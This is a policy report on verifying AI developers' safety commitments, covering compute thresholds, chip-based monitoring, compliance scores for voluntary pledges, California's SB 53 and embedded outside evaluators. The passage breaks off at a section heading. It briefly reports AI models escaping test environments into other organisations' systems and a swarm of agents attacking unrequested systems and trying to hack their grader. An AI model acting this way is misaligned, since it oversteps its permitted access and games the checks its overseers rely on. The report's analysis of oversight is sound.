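# Verification and trust in AI governance: whether monitoring compute should replace reliance on stated commitments

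## What developers promise, what can be checked, and what compute is

Verification, in AI governance, means establishing whether a developer or government is keeping a rule or promise about AI, using evidence it does not control. Verification is needed because much of what the leading developers have undertaken to do about safety consists of stated commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct that outsiders cannot directly check. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In Axios, Basu summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Critics want such promises backed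 by something firmer, and the proposal with the most technical work behind it is to monitor the chips that AI runs on.

A developer could make a promise precise enough to test, such as not training any model past 10^26 arithmetic operations until an intermediate version has passed a set of safety tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same figure as a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The order required American developers to notify the government of training runs larger than that.

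To confirm that the developer had kept this promise, an outsider would need more than the developer's own announcement of its test results. They would need a full count of the chips the developer can use, including rented ones, because a run on unlisted chips would go unnoticed. They would also need a record of what those chips had computed, detailed enough to distinguish one long training run from thousands of small experiments. And they would need proof that the developer ran the tests before reaching the threshold, and on the model in question rather than a weaker one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of ways to verify international AI agreements gives much the same list: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Some of these are easier to check than others. MIRI thinks inspectors could start counting chips in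 data centres almost immediately if given access, whereas the science of testing models is young and AI capabilities are advancing faster than it is.

### Trust, penalties and checks

An outsider who can see none of this may still trust the developer, accepting the promise because of the developer's motives or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes how the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Trust can be betrayed, as when a friend breaks a promise, while a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. Baier attributed the difference to the goodwill people expect from those they trust.

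Goodwill is a lot to expect of a company, and Russell Hardin's account of trustworthiness doesn't require it. On his account, trustworthy people act from their own interest in keeping a relationship going, and so make the other party's interests part of theirs. That fits a developer that wants to keep its customers and placate regulators. But the account has a known weakness, which the encyclopedia illustrates with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to fantasise about them. He wants to keep them, so he has reason to respect the interests they would notice him neglecting, but he can ignore the rest. Similarly, a developer that values its reputation has a motive to keep the parts of its promises that outsiders can see, which mostly excludes what happens on its chips.

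An outsider can rely on a developer without judging its motives if fines, lawsuits or lost contracts would make a breach expensive. But these penalties depend on someone finding the breach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a law that requires safety measures during training. Authorities can punish a firm for breaking that law only if they know it did so.

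Verification supplies that knowledge. It also displaces trust in the philosophers' sense, since the encyclopedia notes that, beyond some point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts them. "Trust, but verify" is therefore an odd maxim if taken literally. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb on 8 December 1987, when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles of that class (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987). Under the treaty, each country hosted resident inspectors from the other, so neither government had to rely on the other's character for its security. The two governments still showed trust by being willing to sign and to let the inspectors in.

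The inspections may even have produced some trust. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the Soviet turn towards accepting verification removed a hurdle that had looked insurmountable, and that the American ambassador, Jack Matlock, saw it as a symbol of the new trust between the two countries. Monitoring may damage a friendship, but this is less of a concern between adversaries, who start with little trust to lose.

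### From principles to verifiable claims

The idea of making developers' promises checkable entered AI policy in April 2020 with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues from OpenAI, Google, and many universities and research institutes. Technology companies had already published many ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues observed that aeroplane passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions surrounding flying, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

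Brundage and colleagues' remedy was the verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. They deliberately set a looser standard than proof. One of their sample promises, that a developer will follow the data-usage protocols it has specified, would meet this standard because an auditor could compare the protocols with the records. A promise to act in line with society's interests would not, because nobody has agreed what observation would show it to be false. Inspection cannot remove this kind of vagueness, which Brundage and colleagues thought was perhaps the most serious obstacle of all.

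Brundage and colleagues sorted the remedies into institutions (outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws), software (records that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did) and hardware. One of the hardware ideas bears on the 10^26 promise. If developers measured and reported their computing in a standard way, an auditor could notice that an organisation had more computing power than its declared project had used, and ask how the rest had been used. They also argued that a developer that cannot check its rivals may cut corners for fear that they are doing the same, and that evidence that they are not would ease the pressure. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not secure responsible conduct without public bodies to align developers' incentives.

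*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, traces the whole field to that paper. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a stake in the matter. The sample claims have become much narrower since. Amodo's include claims that a given set of chips is only running finished models, not training any, and that the model now in use is the same one that passed certain tests.

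*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For advanced AI, it adds that the checking must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information. According to the Board, outsiders could now or soon verify how much compute a developer has, how it divides that compute between training and use, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared safety procedures. But present techniques cannot reliably show an outside party what goes on inside a model.

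The evidence would come from human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, the hardware, and employees with legal protection when they speak up. The Board does not accept self-reporting as a substitute for any of these. The experts it cites disagree about whether hardware-based verification could work between rival states. They range from optimists, who expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, to pessimists, who think it is impossible. Given this disagreement, the brief is best read as describing a research programme.

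### Chips, data centres, training and inference

Compute is short for computing power. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. In a training run, chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust those numbers step by step until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write code for the developer's own staff.

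Training and inference both take place mostly on specialised chips, many of them descended from graphics processors, in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models produce so many answers that inference used most AI compute, Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024. MIRI points out that most chips that run models can also train them. Counting a developer's chips therefore shows the most training it could do, but not how much it is doing.

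Regulators still have several reasons to start with chips. Sastry and colleagues list four properties of compute that data, algorithms and trained models largely lack.

- It is detectable. Large systems fill industrial buildings and already drew up to dozens of megawatts in early 2024, as much as tens of thousands of American households.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out of it, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once.
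- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds.
- Its supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips by the UN Board's figure, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

An algorithm, by contrast, is information that can be copied at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

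The case for monitoring training in particular is that a model has to occupy a large cluster while it is being trained. A single copy of the finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and once someone steals it or its owner publishes it, nobody can keep track of the copies. Training compute also roughly indicates what a model will be able to do, though better algorithms keep weakening that link.

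### How long 10^26 operations take

A chip can perform only so many operations per second, so a given amount of computation takes at least a certain number of days on a given number of chips. Operations are counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. NVIDIA lists the H100, a chip widely used for training, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format common in AI work. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips certain zeros. Without sparsity, the figure is half as large, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, or about 989 trillion.

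Real training runs fall well short of a chip's maximum speed, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model and got between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP per second out of each, or 38 to 43% of the maximum, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40%, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that daily figure gives the number of chip-days it takes.

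| H100 chips | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | about 290 | 13 MW |
| 16,384 | 5.7 × 10^23 | about 177 | 21 MW |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | about 29 | 128 MW |

The power column is based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, and excludes cooling, storage and the wider network. Every row has the same total, about 69 million chip-hours.

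The 40% is an assumption about ordinary practice, which varies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56% for a small run that used 128 H100s for about five days. That works out to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for the main phase of training on NVIDIA's newer B300. The B300's listed maximum of 2,250 trillion operations per second is more than twice the H100's, but at 21% it delivers only about 470 trillion, less than a fifth more than the H100 in the table.

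To rule out a breach, an inspector has to allow for a developer that uses its chips more efficiently than usual. At the full 989 trillion operations per second, which no real run attains, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in 117 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, they would need 59 days. The rule has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that mixed number formats made reports of compute hard to compare.

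Counting chips is thus enough to clear a developer with 1,000 H100s, which would need more than a year and a half to cross the threshold even on the most generous of these assumptions. A developer with 100,000 could cross it in a month of ordinary work, so somebody has to find out what the chips are doing or rely on the developer's word.

### Four positions

Some people think publicity, reputation and law can hold developers to their stated commitments well enough, and sooner than any inspection system could. Others would place inspectors inside the companies, with access to the staff, records and models that a count of chips leaves out. A third group wants governments to agree to monitor chips, so that rivals can limit AI development without trusting one another. Still others think restraint should not wait for verification, because the checks may arrive too late or never work well enough.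 They disagree about whether monitors can find all the chips that matter, whether they can tell what the chips are doing without learning secrets, whether compute is still a good measure of what needs limiting, and whether rival governments and the companies would allow monitoring.

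## The case for relying on stated commitments, and how far they have been kept

A government can get a commitment from an AI company in weeks. A law takes longer, and an inspection system longer still, because someone has to write the rules, set up an agency and hire staff who understand the technology. In the months before the White House Accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. In the Accord, the six signatories committed to ensuring that their models would not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording with those disclosures.

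Promises are also easier to adapt than laws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) mostly criticise how companies have used voluntary measures, but they grant that such measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal, aim at something other than minimising legal risk, and keep one set of practices across countries with different legal systems. Companies can also volunteer information that no legislator has thought to ask for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

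Voluntary promises may also outlast the government that obtained them. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the promises companies made to Biden's White House.

### Who punishes a breach

No regulator enforces these promises, so the case for relying on them depends on whether others can penalize companies that break them. Employees can resign or speak out, customers can buy elsewhere, and rivals can advertise a better record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that similar pressures lead companies to adopt better practices in the first place, a process he calls the "Race to the Top".

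Anthropic's influence on other companies works largely through hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose Anthropic because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which people underestimate because nobody directs it. He also admits that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, its lead speeds up the whole field.

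This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the history of company safety policies fits it fairly well. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models grow more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to have one. California has since required large developers to have such policies.

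Companies gain recruits, and reputation in general, only from what outsiders can see. A recruit can tell which employers have a safety policy, but not which ones follow it when a launch is running late. Current employees can tell, and Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and a rule against retaliation. Departures also draw attention, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Outsiders can learn from such a warning how worried an employee is, but not which promises the company has broken.

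Public opinion also puts some pressure on companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies signed the Accord nine days after the poll closed.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has argued that the law provides a further backstop because companies that neglect security would be punished under security laws. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

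### Promises to governments, 2023 to 2026

The first major set of promises to a government dates from July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders for finding flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were broader, covering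 research on risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then released, so, read literally, it did not apply to a company whose models never caught up with GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best existing model.

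At Seoul in May 2024, companies made the British and South Korean governments promises that were easier to check. Each was to publish a framework for judging severe risks before the next summit in February 2025, including thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Outsiders could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, though they still could not see how the company applied it.

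The Accord of September 2026 has one page of terms and one of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
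- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. There is no stated penalty for ignoring any of these commitments, but Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding.

The Accord originally had no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by the end of January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim" to convene it by the end of January, according to the White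 House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but they are less useful against one that does the minimum. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards due in January are the companies' internal ones, and each company hires its own auditor. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

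### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough assessment of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on every one. They searched what each company had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their own reading, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

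The average score was 52%, Wang and colleagues report in the published abstract. (Another version gives 53%. The individual scores come to about 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%.)

| Company | Score | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
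| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | September 2023 |
| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the gap is weak evidence about the effect of signing.

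Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. One version of the paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores reported alongside it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

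The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

These figures measure public evidence of compliance, not the share of promises that companies kept. The researchers gave a point when they found a public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator described, and a zero when they found none. A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about it would therefore score zero, while a company could earn the point with a policy that its staff ignore. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments,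 the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Security is also the subject on which companies have the best excuse for silence, so the 17% is weak evidence that weights were badly protected and better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether they were.

The wording of the commitments also made compliance hard to judge. The text did not specify what protecting children required, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers recommend that future commitments state the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did. These reports should distinguish changes a company made because of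 its promise from those it would have made anyway.

The Seoul promises allow a fairer test because the companies had promised to publish their policies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 signatories after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. All the companies' risk thresholds were vague and incomplete, including those of companies that had published a policy on time.

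The letter grades reflect the judgement of a group that campaigns for stricter safety practices. But a missing or incomplete document breaches the Seoul promise, whereas it would not have breached most of the 2023 commitments. The Midas Project's results show that most signatories at least partly broke a public promise to two governments, and the promise itself led to no penalty.

### California's SB 53

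Some published commitments now have legal force in California. SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a compute threshold. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

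Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a general claim of deception. Now it also risks a penalty under a law written to enforce such policies. The state enforces what each company has written, so it did not have to decide in detail what safe development requires.

SB 53's main limitation is that companies largely decide what to promise. Their frameworks must cover certain subjects, but a company that sets vague thresholds has little to breach. A company can also redact trade secrets, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not provide for inspectors, so the attorney general depends on companies' own reports of serious incidents and on whistleblowing employees, whom the law protects.

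In an early dispute over SB 53, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI denied this, saying it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework was ambiguous on the point. A year earlier the argument would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but SB 53 made it about whether the company had broken the law. The answer still depended on how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could revise.

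California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, the first state to do so according to The News International. The law may eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

### Rewriting the promise

Companies often revise their safety policies. Anthropic lists three new versions of its scaling policy within ten weeks of 2026, effective on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. It publishes a marked-up copy of each, so anyone can see what has changed. Adaptability is one of the main arguments for relying on promises, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when a company removes a promise because keeping it would be expensive.

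Anthropic's policy in force during 2025 committed the company to pause training a model whose capabilities called for stronger security than it had in place. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause alone. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped by itself would leave the field to less careful ones. This is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it first promised to pause.

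OpenAI had added a similar exit clause to its framework in April 2025. The company reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise much.

Both changes are hard to reconcile with Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company leads its competitors to raise their standards. Two of the highest scorers on the 2023 commitments loosened their promises because of what less careful rivals did or might do. Hiring and publicity may be enough to spread a testing method, but not to make a company stop training while its competitors continue.

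Anthropic has kept smaller promises. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such prompts. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so outsiders have to take its success largely on trust. But unlike most of the 2023 commitments, the goal had both a deadline and a standard of comparison.

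### Judging the trigger

Many safety policies take effect only when a model or a company reaches some threshold, and usually the company decides when that has happened. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would reach it if it built a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helped to double the pace of improvement, so that one year brought as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate.

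For the second route, the policy also requires that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, without waiting to observe it. This is reasonable because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is over. But it means an outsider has to check a forecast, and the baseline is itself an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help.

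Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus for its planned sale of shares:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not of what it had observed from current ones.

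The day before the last of these, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Meanwhile, the outside evaluator METR had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

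Anthropic's declaration that the threshold had been met counts in its favour, because a company that always judged its own trigger to suit itself might have waited. Anthropic also made the declaration in a prospectus, where American securities law can make a company liable for serious misstatements. But the announcement may not have been against its interests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who accepts that plan would be pleased to hear that research is accelerating.

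Meeting the threshold also puts a fairly light burden on Anthropic. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to respond by recording critical development work and having AI search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The plan also includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports subject to outside review. These measures would make the research easier to watch but would not limit its speed. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

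### Whether partial compliance is enough

Karpf (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf thinks Amodei is probably sincere but puts commercial ambition first, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise any that get in its way. He compares voluntary oversight to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He would prefer more aggressive enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission to rules that the industry helps to shape.

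The abandoned promise to pause supports Karpf's point about revision. His claim that the proposals all benefit Anthropic is more doubtful. Amodei now wants legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself, which would bind Anthropic too, although a leading company might not mind a rule that also slowed its competitors.

The natural reply to Karpf is that a promise can change what a company does even if the company keeps only part of it. Events before the Seoul deadline of 10 February 2025 give this some support. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in the preceding ten days, and xAI published a draft. The timing is hard to explain if the promise played no part. The Midas Project still found fault with all the policies it graded, but critics can quote a flawed framework, and since January 2026 California's attorney general may be able to enforce one. There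 would have been no frameworks to quote or enforce if governments had waited for a perfect inspection system.

This reply works best for promises that take little money or effort to keep. Publishing a framework takes a few employees a few months. Hiring an auditor, as the Accord's signatories are due to do by the end of December, costs little for companies of their size. A company that promised to train more slowly than a rival could lose its lead, and the evidence that reputation can hold companies to such a promise is poor. Anthropic withdrew its closest equivalent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards a framework he wants to see in law.

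## The case for outside inspectors within the company

An outside inspector working within an AI company can check things that its announcements leave out. If the company had promised, as in the earlier example, to pass safety tests before training past 10^26 operations, the inspector could look up when the tests took place, compare the version tested with the one in training, and ask the engineers whether anyone cut the tests short. Supporters of this approach want to place such inspectors, known as embedded evaluators, in every leading company, with continuing access much like an employee's.

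Outside inspectors are most needed for work that a company does before it releases anything. AI companies increasingly use AI to develop better AI, and the public learns about this mainly from what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these disclosures "patchy" and voluntary, and says the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the trend.

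### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made embedded evaluators the first step in a plan to slow AI development. He wanted to slow down because AI systems had started to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because progress might outrun researchers' ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

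Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from them about systems that can.

Under the plan, each leading company would admit a team of evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The steps can overlap, but Amodei considers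 the evaluators key to verifying any promise about pacing, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison holds for what the evaluators can see but not for their powers, because Anthropic invited its evaluators and can ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do with its regulator. Amodei seems to accept that invitations are not enough, since he called on governments to require other leading companies to host evaluators too.

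In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. The last two principles depend on the first three, because a regulator cannot enforce a speed limit without a way to measure how fast development is moving.

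This goes well beyond Anthropic's earlier request, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of them. Such a reviewer reads what the company wrote, while an embedded evaluator can look at the records behind it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points.

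### Who the evaluators are

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. The public would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer have to rely on the company's assessment of itself.

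METR sent six people to Anthropic, which gave them equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has required redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the removed material.

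These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access get better evidence, but the company also has more reason to censor them.

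Anthropic also has an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In it, Anthropic also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself for now, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A large consulting firm may not depend on any one client, but the team doing the work could still worry about losing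 the contract.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

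The ties are a good reason to discount METR's favourable verdicts on Anthropic, but its verdicts have often been unfavourable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer, and METR's autumn assessment shows how it matters in practice.

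### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

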